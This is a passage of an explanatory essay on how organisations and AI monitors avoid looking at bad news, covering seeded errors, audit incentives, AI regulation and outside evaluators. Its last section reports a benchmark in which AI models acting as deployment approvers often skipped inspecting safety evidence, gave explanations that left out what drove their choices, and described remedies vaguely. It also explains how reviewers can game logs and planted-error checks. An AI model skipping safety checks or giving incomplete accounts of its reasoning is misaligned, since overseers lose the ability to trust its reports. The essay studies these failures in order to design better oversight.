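Public inquiries rarely examine decisions like these, because a danger that a company prevents leaves no victims. Cases drawn from inquiries will therefore make overseers look worse than they are. The companies' statements can't show how often developers look either, because outsiders don't know which tests the developers chose not to run. Acting on bad news may have been easier for these companies than for Golightly's department. They could add safeguards and still release their models, whereas an honest legal review of Robodebt could have ended the scheme and forced the government to repay what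 it had collected.

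## Ways to make a failure to look visible

The Robodebt inquiries had to work out years later who had read which document. An organization can avoid some of this trouble by recording at the time whether its overseers look. A record of opened pages is easy to collect but doesn't show whether anyone read them. An employer can test whether an overseer would notice a fault by planting one, called a seeded error, without telling her.

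### How seeded errors work

Yin and colleagues describe two ways to make seeded errors. The insurer could alter a correct draft from the system, for example so that it ignores a doctor's letter. Or it could replay an old claim in which the system overlooked a letter and a reviewer corrected the mistake.

Altered drafts are easy to produce in large numbers, but reviewers may learn to recognize them if the errors don't resemble the system's own. A replayed mistake looks natural because it is genuine, though the insurer would have to update the dates and keep the claim away from anyone who might remember it. The insurer would also need a stock of past mistakes, which would include only those that somebody caught, so replays can't test for the kinds that every reviewer overlooks. Mixing the two methods makes seeded errors harder to recognize.

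The size of the planted error also matters. A careful reviewer may reasonably let it pass if the insurer changes an estimated cost by a few dollars, but even a careless one will notice three added zeros. Whether the error is unusually easy to correct matters less, as long as finding it takes as much reading as finding a real one.

The software records whether the reviewer corrects or rejects the draft with the seeded error. If she approves it, the software must block the draft before it affects a patient, and should then show her what she missed. Her score is the share of seeded errors she catches. A reviewer who rejected everything would score 100 percent, so the insurer also has to count how often she rejects sound drafts.

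A reviewer's score can fall even if she is still looking. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) distinguishes a person's ability to detect something from their readiness to raise an alarm. In a laboratory study, airport screeners who worked for an hour stayed just as able to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones, but their readiness to raise an alarm changed. A reviewer might similarly begin to demand stronger evidence before she rejects a draft.

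Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a seeded error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. These are sensible responses to fatigue or lack of skill, but they would do little for a reviewer who prefers not to know.

### Paying reviewers to catch seeded errors

In the earlier model, paying for correct drafts became ruinously expensive as the AI improved. Yin and colleagues solve this by paying the reviewer only for seeded errors. The employer plants errors in a share ρ of the drafts and pays a bonus b for each one she catches. She earns nothing extra for an ordinary draft or a miss. As before, she catches an error with probability e, her effort, which costs her e²/2. Her expected payoff per draft is therefore

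ρbe − e²/2,

and it is highest when

e = ρb.

The AI's error rate does not appear in this formula. If the employer plants errors in 5 percent of drafts and pays a bonus of 10 for each one caught, the reviewer chooses an effort of 0.5, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per draft. When the employer paid for correct drafts instead and the AI erred once in a thousand drafts, the same effort cost almost 500 per draft.

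The employer could also plant fake errors in 1 percent of drafts and pay 50 for each one caught. This produces the same effort at the same expected cost, and the reviewer spends less time on fake errors. But the employer would need five times as many drafts to measure the reviewer's performance equally well, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

The scheme depends on reviewers not knowing which drafts are seeded. Suppose a reviewer can recognize some of the seeded drafts, so she puts the chance that any other draft is seeded at 4 percent instead of 5. Her effort on the other drafts falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can recognize every seeded draft at a glance, she will correct those and ignore the rest, and her employer will still see a perfect score.

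Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in computer simulations, including one in which workers made only 25 to 75 percent of the expected effort. The scheme still did better than the alternatives, but the simulated workers responded to incentives as the model assumes, and real reviewers may not.

The model also gives the reviewer only one reason not to look, which is the effort. The following extension, which is not in the paper, adds a fixed personal burden of knowing, k. She bears it whenever she looks at a draft, no matter how carefully, perhaps because she dreads what she may find or fears that someone will later hold her knowledge against her.

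If she looks at all, her best effort is still ρb, because k is the same at every level of effort. Looking then earns her (ρb)² in expected bonuses and costs her (ρb)²/2 in effort, so she looks only if

k ≤ (ρb)²/2.

With the numbers above, the limit is 0.125. A reviewer whose k is 0.1 makes an effort of 0.5, but one whose k is 0.15 doesn't look at all. A payment scheme that prevents laziness may therefore fail to prevent willful ignorance.

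A larger bonus can overcome a small cost of knowing. When k is 0.15, a bonus of about 11 is enough. But if k were 5, the employer would have to offer 110 for each seeded error. The reviewer would then make a full effort and earn an average of 5.50 in bonuses per draft, 22 times as much as in the original example. An overseer who fears losing her job may have a cost of knowing that no realistic bonus would cover.

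Some drawbacks of knowing arise only when the reviewer finds a genuine fault. If each such discovery reduces her payoff by K and the AI errs with probability p, her best effort is ρb − pK, or zero if that is negative. If K is 5, her effort barely changes when the AI errs in one draft out of a thousand, but she stops looking when it errs in one out of ten. The bonus is therefore least effective when the AI most needs checking. An employer can lower K, for instance by letting her keep her fee when she returns a claim and giving the repair work to someone else.

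### Fictional threats in real luggage

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the fictional threat removed.

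*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners who caught more fictional threats were also more likely to catch the real items. Those with a detection rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. For a screener with an average chance of passing, that would mean an increase from 79 percent to about 85 percent.

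However, screeners found 79 percent of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for the projected images of fictional threats. A screener who catches 90 percent of fictional threats will probably catch fewer than 90 percent of real ones.

Some of the images are unconvincing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from an airport where the average detection rate was 88 percent. The screeners considered 34 percent unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 percent of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with the threat in a bag.

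To fix this, Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend putting more of the threats in bags. They would still put some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking there. The insurer has the same problem if convincing errors are easier to plant in large claims. It should still plant some in small claims, or reviewers will learn that those are safe to skip.

Screeners may also learn to recognize the images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied stored about 1,000 threat images for each of its two types of X-ray machine and replaced at least 10 percent of them a year. Detection rates rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners became more skilled or perhaps because they had seen the same guns before. When nearly everyone scores well, it also becomes harder to tell careful screeners from careless ones by their scores.

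Even a good test needs many seeded errors to measure one person reliably. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people and the rest is chance. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 seeded errors. If the same number were enough at the insurer, a reviewer who handled 150 drafts a day, 5 percent of them seeded, would reach it in about six weeks. A deployment approver who makes four decisions a year would never reach it, so seeded errors are much better suited to reviewers and monitors who handle many alerts.

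Projected threats can even create false confidence. After the system reports that an image contained no fictional threat, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe. This is one reason Buser and colleagues would not replace covert tests with projected images. Covert tests remind screeners that a threat may be real.

An organization can also fail to look at the results. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, requires retraining for screeners who score below a target. But *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that nearly 14 percent of airports sent headquarters no results in fiscal year 2013. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. It had also switched off the projections on some new machines for an extended period because of incompatible software.

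These gaps have innocent explanations. Some older machines required staff to upload results by hand, and some small airports had no flights for part of the year. GAO has since marked its recommendation to collect complete results as implemented. Still, a testing program can officially exist for years without anyone at headquarters knowing where it is running.

GAO also reported that in 2015 the TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local staff had been running at 40 airports, and that screeners did worse when the contractor ran them. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of the ten airports GAO contacted, officials said they had trouble finding testers whom the screeners wouldn't recognize. If the manager of a claims team plants the errors, the team may likewise hear about them in advance, and the manager will look better as a result.

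The airport evidence is mainly about attention and skill. Screeners normally want to know if a bag contains a bomb, so these studies can't show whether seeded errors would change the behavior of an overseer who has strong reasons not to know about a problem.

### Logs, timing, written reasons and second reviews

An access log records which pages an overseer opened and when. If the insurer kept one, its reviewer could no longer be sure that nobody would find out if she left a claim's documents unread. In the self-image model, this should increase her discomfort at not looking, provided somebody reads the log.

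A reviewer at an insurer can defeat a log of the pages she opens by opening every page and reading none. Recording the time she spends on each page would expose one-second visits, but she could leave a page open while she answers her email. The insurer could learn more by planting errors that she could catch only by reading the pages. If she regularly opens those pages for a minute and still approves the drafts with the errors, she is either not reading the pages or not understanding them.

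Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns in how people review. Warning signs include reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the AI's work is more complex, and overseers who ask for no more information when the stakes rise. These checks are harder to game than a minimum time per page, because an overseer has to look at a case to know that it is complex. But people also get faster with practice, so a warning sign is a reason to test a reviewer with seeded errors before accusing her of anything.

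An employer that judges people by how many pages they open may get worse oversight. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with relevant expertise 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check them all, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they concentrated on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. Judging reviewers by an access log alone would favor those who opened everything. The employer could instead let reviewers choose which files to open, and plant errors to test whether they choose well.

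A review process could also require written reasons. For important decisions, Mitchell and colleagues propose questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also suggest that overseers record their own judgment before they see the AI's, so that it can be compared with the final decision. A form could also require the reviewer to state whether she opened the log. If she hadn't, she would have to admit it or lie. In the wiggle room experiments, far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to say so.

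A reviewer under pressure who must write a reason for each claim will soon reuse one sentence that fits them all, or ask an AI to write one. Asking for a detail from the file, such as the date of the latest doctor's letter, makes copying harder, though an AI can supply that too. A second person can check a sample of the reasons against the files and look for any that would fit every claim.

The second person could also repeat the whole review for a random sample of approved drafts, without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This can uncover kinds of real errors that nobody thought to plant. But when errors are rare, it is a poor measure of whether the first reviewer looked. Suppose the AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 drafts and the first reviewer catches half of them. A perfect second reviewer who rechecks 500 of the approved drafts will find 0.25 missed errors on average. If the insurer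 instead plants errors in 500 drafts, the first reviewer will miss about 250 of them.

Reviewers can get around second reviews if they can guess which drafts the insurer will sample. For example, they may check large claims carefully and approve the others without looking. The second reviewer may also save effort by approving everything, but the insurer can test for this by including seeded errors in the sample.

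Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer may use the data for other purposes, such as performance reviews. They also cite Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Using several measures helps because they are harder to fake all at once, but it also increases surveillance.

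Access logs can also make looking more dangerous for the reviewer. If a patient sues, the log may be proof that she had the relevant page open. She would then appear worse for having opened the page and missed the letter than if she had never opened it. If her employer judges her the same way, the log makes it riskier for her to know as well as more uncomfortable not to look, and she could end up less willing to look than before.

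### Rewarding the check, whatever it finds

Company auditors face a similar problem. An auditor who notices something odd in a client's accounts should investigate, but investigating takes time, annoys the client and often ends with an innocent explanation. In 2016 Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart studied how superiors on audit teams rate staff who investigate. The staff member's judgments and actions were the same in every case, and only the result varied. According to a summary of the study, Brazel's *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, the ratings depended on whether the investigation found a misstatement.

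Staff received credit when a check found a problem, but significantly lower ratings when an equally justified check found nothing. The International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) notes that this happened even when staff had kept their superior informed and the superior had approved the investigation. In a 2019 research note, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues found the same penalty, and their attempt to reduce it failed.

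Suppose a justified check takes an overseer 0.5 units of effort and has a 10 percent chance of finding a fault. If it finds nothing, her supervisor marks her down, which is as bad for her as 2 units of effort. The reward for finding a fault would have to be at least 23 units to make the check worth her while, because (0.9 × 2 + 0.5) / 0.1 = 23. If the chance is only 1 percent, the reward has to be at least 248. Paying for correct drafts had the same problem.

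Suppose the employer drops the penalty and pays her for the check itself. A payment of 0.5 covers her effort whether the chance of a fault is 10 percent, 1 percent or zero. The employer should therefore reward a justified check whatever it finds. If finding a fault means losing a bonus or doing a week of unpaid repair work, she still has a reason not to look.

An employer that pays for checks will get some pointless ones, so it should reward only checks that were reasonable given what the overseer knew beforehand, and use seeded errors to confirm that she carries them out. A supervisor who already knows the result may find it hard to judge fairly whether a check was reasonable. Approving an investigation in advance didn't protect the auditors, so it may be better for the supervisor to record a rating before the result comes in, or for someone who never learns the result to rate the check.

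Rewarding checks only occasionally may do harm. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* (Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, 2021) tested rewards for justified checks that had taken extra time and found nothing. In three experiments, which Shipman (2021) summarizes for North Carolina State University, such a reward could make auditors less skeptical on later tasks. They treated it as unexpected luck and became reluctant to risk another investigation. They were also less sensitive to warning signs and less willing to tell their managers about serious ones. When a supervisor rewarded these checks consistently, auditors became less afraid of the risk and more skeptical. If an insurer praises one reviewer for a fruitless check and marks down the next, both will probably become less willing to open the log.

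## Ways to make not looking costly or impossible

A reviewer can still decide not to look, even if she knows that her employer plants errors in the drafts she reviews. Her employer can make that harder by putting the evidence in front of her or requiring her to sign for what she examined. Legislators can make it harder for the employer to avoid looking by requiring it to test its systems. Outsiders or an AI model can also look, whether or not anyone in the company wants to know.

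### Evidence before the approve button

The insurer could disable the approve button until the log has appeared on the reviewer's screen. Most players who stayed ignorant in Grossman's experiments did so by doing nothing, and the reviewer would no longer have that option.

Forcing overseers to see the evidence helps only if they would act on it. By the earlier rough estimate from the laboratory games, a little under half of the players who avoided the facts would have acted on them. If overseers are similar, forced display would have no effect on the rest of those who avoid looking.

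Reading 150 logs a day at 20 seconds each also takes 50 minutes. If the manager keeps the quota of eight seconds per claim, reviewers will learn to click through the log without reading it. The insurer could shorten the display to one sentence, such as "The system did not use the doctor's letter of March 3", but someone or something would first have to notice the omission.

The display also has to come in time. According to an article in The Parliament Magazine, the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, after nearly 20 minutes in autonomous mode. The article also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's bad advice, even though they used it over several rounds and received an explanation of how it worked. Laboratory evidence therefore supports showing people simple facts by default,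 but gives less reason to expect much from a forced explanation.

Forced display could reduce evidence. If a hospital puts every completed evaluation on the approval screen, a manager who expects bad news has a new reason not to order one. The screen should therefore list the evaluations the hospital expects and clearly mark any that are missing.

### Pay that does not depend on the release

An employer can also remove the financial reason for avoiding bad news. In the self-image model, the hospital approver left the report unread if her discomfort at doing so was below 3, because a 30 percent chance of a fault put her bonus of 10 at risk. If the hospital pays her a fixed salary instead, a fault costs her no money, though she might still lose the goodwill of colleagues who wanted the launch. If that goodwill is worth 2 to her, the threshold falls to 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so a much milder discomfort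 is enough to make her read the report.

Chan's loan experiment supports separating pay from the outcome, since people were more likely to avoid the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment. But many people with a fixed bonus avoided it too, so this change would probably remove only a small part of the problem.

An approver who earns the same whatever she does also has no financial reason to make an effort. If her superiors blame her for faults but never for delays, she may reject sound systems to be safe. Her independence may also be only formal. If her manager earns a launch bonus and writes her performance review, she still has good reason to worry about what the report contains.

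### A signature that lists the evidence

Employers often name an overseer without recording what that person does. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns companies that an organizational chart does not prove oversight. A useful record names the reviewer and states what she has authority to decide, what should make her intervene and whom she should then tell. A sign-off could also list which documents she opened and which she did not.

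The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires an American company's chief executive and chief financial officer to state that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. That requirement alone would reward ignorance, but they must also state that they have set up controls to bring important information to their attention and have recently evaluated those controls. An executive who arranges not to hear bad news may therefore be signing a false statement, even without learning what the news was.

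Executives who sign a false certification can still plead ignorance in criminal court, because the act's criminal penalties depend on what they knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. His lawyers argued that subordinates had hidden a huge accounting fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. A judge in a civil case later held him liable for about $2.9 billion. One case can't show how many other executives asked more questions because they had to sign.

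A busy approver may sign without reading, so someone has to check. Suppose leaving the report unread would cause her a discomfort of 2, below the original threshold of 3. If the hospital investigates one signature in ten, and the penalty for a false one is equivalent to 20, signing unread adds an expected penalty of 2. The total of 4 exceeds the threshold, so she reads the report. Without the investigations, the hospital relies on her dislike of lying.

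She could also examine very little and still write a truthful statement, such as "I reviewed the summary." The form should therefore specify the minimum she has to examine and require a reason for anything she skips.

Signatures can also put the blame on the wrong person. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) warn in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that an overseer can become a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for a person who absorbs the blame for a faulty system while the system stays in use. They distinguish between people who can only stop a system and people who help shape its results. For example, a route planner might offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or work out the departure time, stops and route with the driver step by step.

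Chiodo and colleagues think that overseers who can only accept a system's output or stop the system may be especially likely to get tired, trust it too much and lack courage. Working with the system step by step makes the result easier to explain, but it also makes it harder to say who is responsible, so a signature looks most convincing where the overseer had the least influence. The insurer could avoid scapegoating the reviewer by making her manager sign too, and state how much time the reviewer had for each claim and whether she could reject it. This proposal is based only on reasoning.

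### Duties to test, keep logs and report

A law can require oversight even when no one in the company wants it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them for effective human oversight. *Article 26* of the act, published by the European Commission, requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the systems and keep their automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

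Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for those in products that already have safety rules, such as toys. One reason was that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one had appeared by then.

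The regulation exempts most systems already on the market or in use on those dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A company could therefore avoid the duties by launching early and changing little. It might also put off a repair that would count as a significant change.

The wording of Article 26 affects how much a deployer gains from ignorance. A deployer that has "reason to consider" that a system may present a risk must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. An authority could argue that a deployer had such a reason even if nobody there drew the obvious conclusion. But a deployer has to report a serious incident only once it has "identified" one, so a deployer that never investigates complaints may never have anything to report.

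Deployers only have to keep the logs they control, and may be able to delete them after six months. The Robodebt inquiries relied on emails more than five years old. A company worried about lawsuits could delete its logs as soon as the law allowed, or leave them with its supplier. A company could also keep its logs without anyone reading them.

Regulators will have some ways to deal with this. For certain operators, the EU's AI Office can inspect a company's premises, appoint independent experts and order the company to preserve documents. It can also fine a company for supplying misleading information. These powers can stop deletions once an investigation begins, but can't recover what the company has already deleted.

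The European Union also removed one excuse for not looking. Organizations could object that privacy law prevented them from using data on race to test a system for racial bias. The amended act also lets deployers process such data, under strict safeguards, when this is necessary to detect and correct bias, though the permission doesn't require anyone to run the test.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. As in Article 26, the duty to report begins only when the developer discovers something. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that SB 53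 and the EU's AI Act largely leave the methods of risk assessment undefined. A developer could therefore comply by choosing tests it expects its model to pass.

It is too early to know whether the European duties make overseers look. The article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, recommended randomized trials to test whether human oversight works for each high-risk use. It also said lawmakers should accept that oversight may sometimes fail. Such trials would provide better evidence than a company's record of having appointed an overseer.

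### A law that lets employers decide whether it applies

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to pay for an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the impact ratio for women is 30/50 = 0.6. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

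The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, which the city's rules define as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40 percent and the interview and references 30 percent each needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 35 percent for the score, 40 for the interview and 25 for the references, it probably no longer needs one, although the software is the same and may reject mostly the same people.

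Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered by New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

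The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, some may have thought theirs fell outside the law, and others may have put the report where the students couldn't find it. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Most of the employers were ones that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to other kinds of work.

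Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fail this test. Several auditors had clients who paid for a required audit and then didn't publish it. Those clients had looked, so they were hiding the results rather than avoiding them. Other employers may have skipped the audit because they expected a bad result, but the data can't show how many did.

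An employer has a clear financial reason to avoid an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require employers to correct a disparity. But a published disparity may help someone sue under other laws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer sees a 40 percent chance of a bad result, which would cost it $1 million in legal disputes. Auditing then costs it $400,000 on average, plus the auditor's fee. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year. That fine would deter this employer only if the chance of paying it in full were above about 73 percent.

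The actual chance seems to have been far lower. The city department responsible for the law relied on complaints, but 75 percent of state auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology experts. It has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

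The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. In 2026, a state audit criticized the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the city's latest annual report listed a record number of tools.

Local Law 144 is good evidence that a duty to audit can produce few published audits when employers decide whether it applies and nobody checks their answer. It doesn't show that a stricter law would work. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring tools for jobs in New York, and stricter enforcement might lead others to do the same. Lawmakers could at least require every employer that uses a hiring tool to register it and, if the employer doesn't audit the tool, to give a written reason that a regulator could check.

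### Outsiders with access

The state auditors found far more than the city department did, although both had the same documents. Outside auditors may have less reason to avoid a bad finding, because they don't have to repair the fault or explain why nobody noticed it earlier. But they can find little without access. Under the New York rules, the auditor has to work out how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

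AI companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

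OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements make it harder to stay ignorant. A deployment approver can decline to order a test, but an outsider with an employee's access may ask why. The terms still leave the companies some control. An agreed scope may leave out the systems that most need checking, and a delay could keep a finding from the public until after a launch. OpenAI can only request a delay, but an assessor that hopes to renew its agreement may find it hard to refuse. Companies may also prefer agreeable assessors, much as deciders in the laboratory market preferred quiet advisers.

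Employees could also write less down or skip tests whose results an outsider would see. They may become less careful if they assume that METR would notice any serious problem. Human Services made a similar mistake when it treated the Ombudsman's conclusion as a reason not to seek legal advice. The New York audit gives some evidence that independent reviewers find more, but both AI companies' arrangements are too new to show whether embedded outsiders find dangers that insiders avoided looking for.

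### Protection for those who search and report

A safe harbor encourages overseers to look by reducing the liability that knowledge creates, rather than by penalizing ignorance as a duty to look does. The employers in New York had no such protection. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body had issued guidance on safe harbors for audits under local laws, so publishing an honest audit could expose an employer to a discrimination case.

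The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers ask outside lawyers for a "privileged review" of their bias audits, one that the company may be able to keep confidential in court. This lets an employer look for bias with less risk, but it doesn't oblige them to disclose or fix what they find.

An example with invented numbers shows what a public safe harbor would have to do. Suppose a company has already deployed an AI system, and there is a 20 percent chance that a fault in it has injured people.

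- If the company doesn't test, it will pay $5 million for past injuries and $40 million for future ones if the fault exists. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 45 = $9 million.
- If it tests and finds the fault, it will repair it for $30 million, but the test report will help past victims win $50 million. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 80 = $16 million.

The company therefore doesn't test. Suppose a safe harbor keeps the report out of court if the company repairs the fault and reports it promptly. The company again pays only $5 million for past injuries, so testing costs it 0.2 × 35 = $7 million on average, and it runs the test. Past victims get no more than if the company hadn't tested, but the repair prevents further injuries.

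Denying victims the evidence may seem unfair. A narrower safe harbor that waives only punitive damages can leave victims more of their compensation and get companies to test, if the law also makes ignorance more expensive. Suppose that $20 million of the $50 million is compensation and the rest is punitive damages. With only the punitive damages waived, testing would cost 0.2 × 50 = $10 million, slightly more than ignorance, so the company still wouldn't test. It would test if courts also raised the future liability of companies that hadn't tested from $40 million to more than $45 million.

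Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose combining the two approaches for AI incidents. Companies would have to disclose severe incidents, while a voluntary database at a federal agency would collect anonymous reports. Their model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names from the reports that pilots and others send. American aviation regulators generally don't penalize pilots for unintentional violations they promptly report to the system.

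The reviewer at the insurer, who may have approved faulty drafts last week, is like a pilot who has made a mistake that nobody noticed. A promise not to punish her for those approvals would make it safer for her to open the log. But a pilot's mistake can endanger the pilot, which gives pilots a personal reason to want others to learn from it, while the reviewer's mistakes harm only patients. Because of this difference, aviation is an encouraging precedent, but the case for safe harbors in AI oversight still rests mainly on reasoning.

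A safe harbor with weak conditions could make matters worse. A company might report a fault to gain protection and then leave it unfixed, or flood the database with trivial reports. Protection should depend on the company fixing the fault within a set time, and should end if the company hides part of what it found.

### Giving an AI model the first look

An AI monitor could read every log before the reviewer sees the draft and tell her if the system overlooked a letter. It has no career to lose and doesn't get tired after a hundred claims, but it may also decline to look. In the main part of SAFE, Tafveez's September 2026 benchmark of AI models as deployment approvers, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the available safety evidence in 96 percent of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72 percent, GPT-5.5 in 68 percent and o3 in 48 percent.

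Whether the models inspected depended most on how much effort it took to get the evidence and how severe the possible fault was. As severity rose from negligible to high, GPT-5.5's inspection rate rose from 39 percent to nearly 100 percent, and Sonnet's from 51 to 98 percent. Tafveez also reran cases in which a model had skipped the inspection, this time without the charge for inspecting, and the models inspected in 91 to 100 percent of them.

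Duties mattered much less. Removing the duty to repair whatever the inspection revealed changed none of GPT-5.5's selected decisions and 8 percent of Sonnet's, though it changed 64 percent of o3's. When inspecting meant losing many points, a duty made some models inspect more often. With a 60-point deduction, adding a duty raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33 to 47 percent and Opus's from 72 to 92 percent.

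The models usually explained their choices as calculations of expected payoff, but they didn't follow such calculations closely. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure cost 150 and a canceled launch earned nothing. If every fault would cause a failure, and a fault has probability p, launching without looking earns 100(1 − p) − 150p on average. Looking first, at a charge of c, earns 100(1 − p) − c. Looking is therefore worthwhile when

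150p > c.

At a charge of 60, a model should look if the chance of a fault is above 40 percent. That chance should matter a great deal, but raising it from 10 to 70 percent increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points, averaged over all charges.

None of the models' explanations for skipping an inspection mentioned a wish to stay ignorant. This is weak evidence that there was no such wish, because Tafveez classified any explanation that compared payoffs as a calculation, and the explanations often left out things that had changed the models' decisions. The experiment also offered the models an explicit choice to inspect, so it doesn't show whether they would notice missing evidence on their own.

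An operator should load the logs into the AI monitor's input automatically, so that looking takes no effort and isn't optional. The operator should also avoid giving the monitor a goal that depends on the launch, for the same reason that a hospital should not pay its approver for launching.

Finding a fault isn't enough if the monitor's advice is vague. After inspecting, the models stopped the launch in 88 to 100 percent of the cases where they should have. But when GPT-5.5 and o3 chose to launch with a partial remedy, they didn't describe the remedy concretely in over 90 percent of their explanations. An overseer could approve such a recommendation without knowing what will be repaired.

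The reviewer may also stop checking drafts herself once an AI monitor flags faults for her. Suppose she used to catch half of all faults, and the monitor now flags a share *a* of them, which she always corrects. If she still checks the other drafts and catches half of the remaining faults, the total share caught is *a* + 0.5(1 − *a*). If she stops checking them, it is only *a*. A monitor that flags 89 percent of faults is an improvement either way, since the total is about 94 percent if she keeps checking and 89 percent if she stops. But a monitor that flags 40 percent raises the total to 70 percent if she keeps checking and lowers it to 40 percent if she stops.

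Anthropic's test with dangerous commands gives some evidence for this design, since its automated check blocked far more of them than the human testers did. But that test measured detection, and nobody had a reason to avoid the result. An AI monitor would make it harder for the insurer's reviewer to stay ignorant, but her manager would still choose which documents it reads and how serious a fault must be to trigger an alert. A manager who doesn't want to hear about missing letters could set that threshold very high, or switch the monitor off because it raises too many alerts. The insurer should therefore record every change to these settings and have someone outside the claims team approve it.
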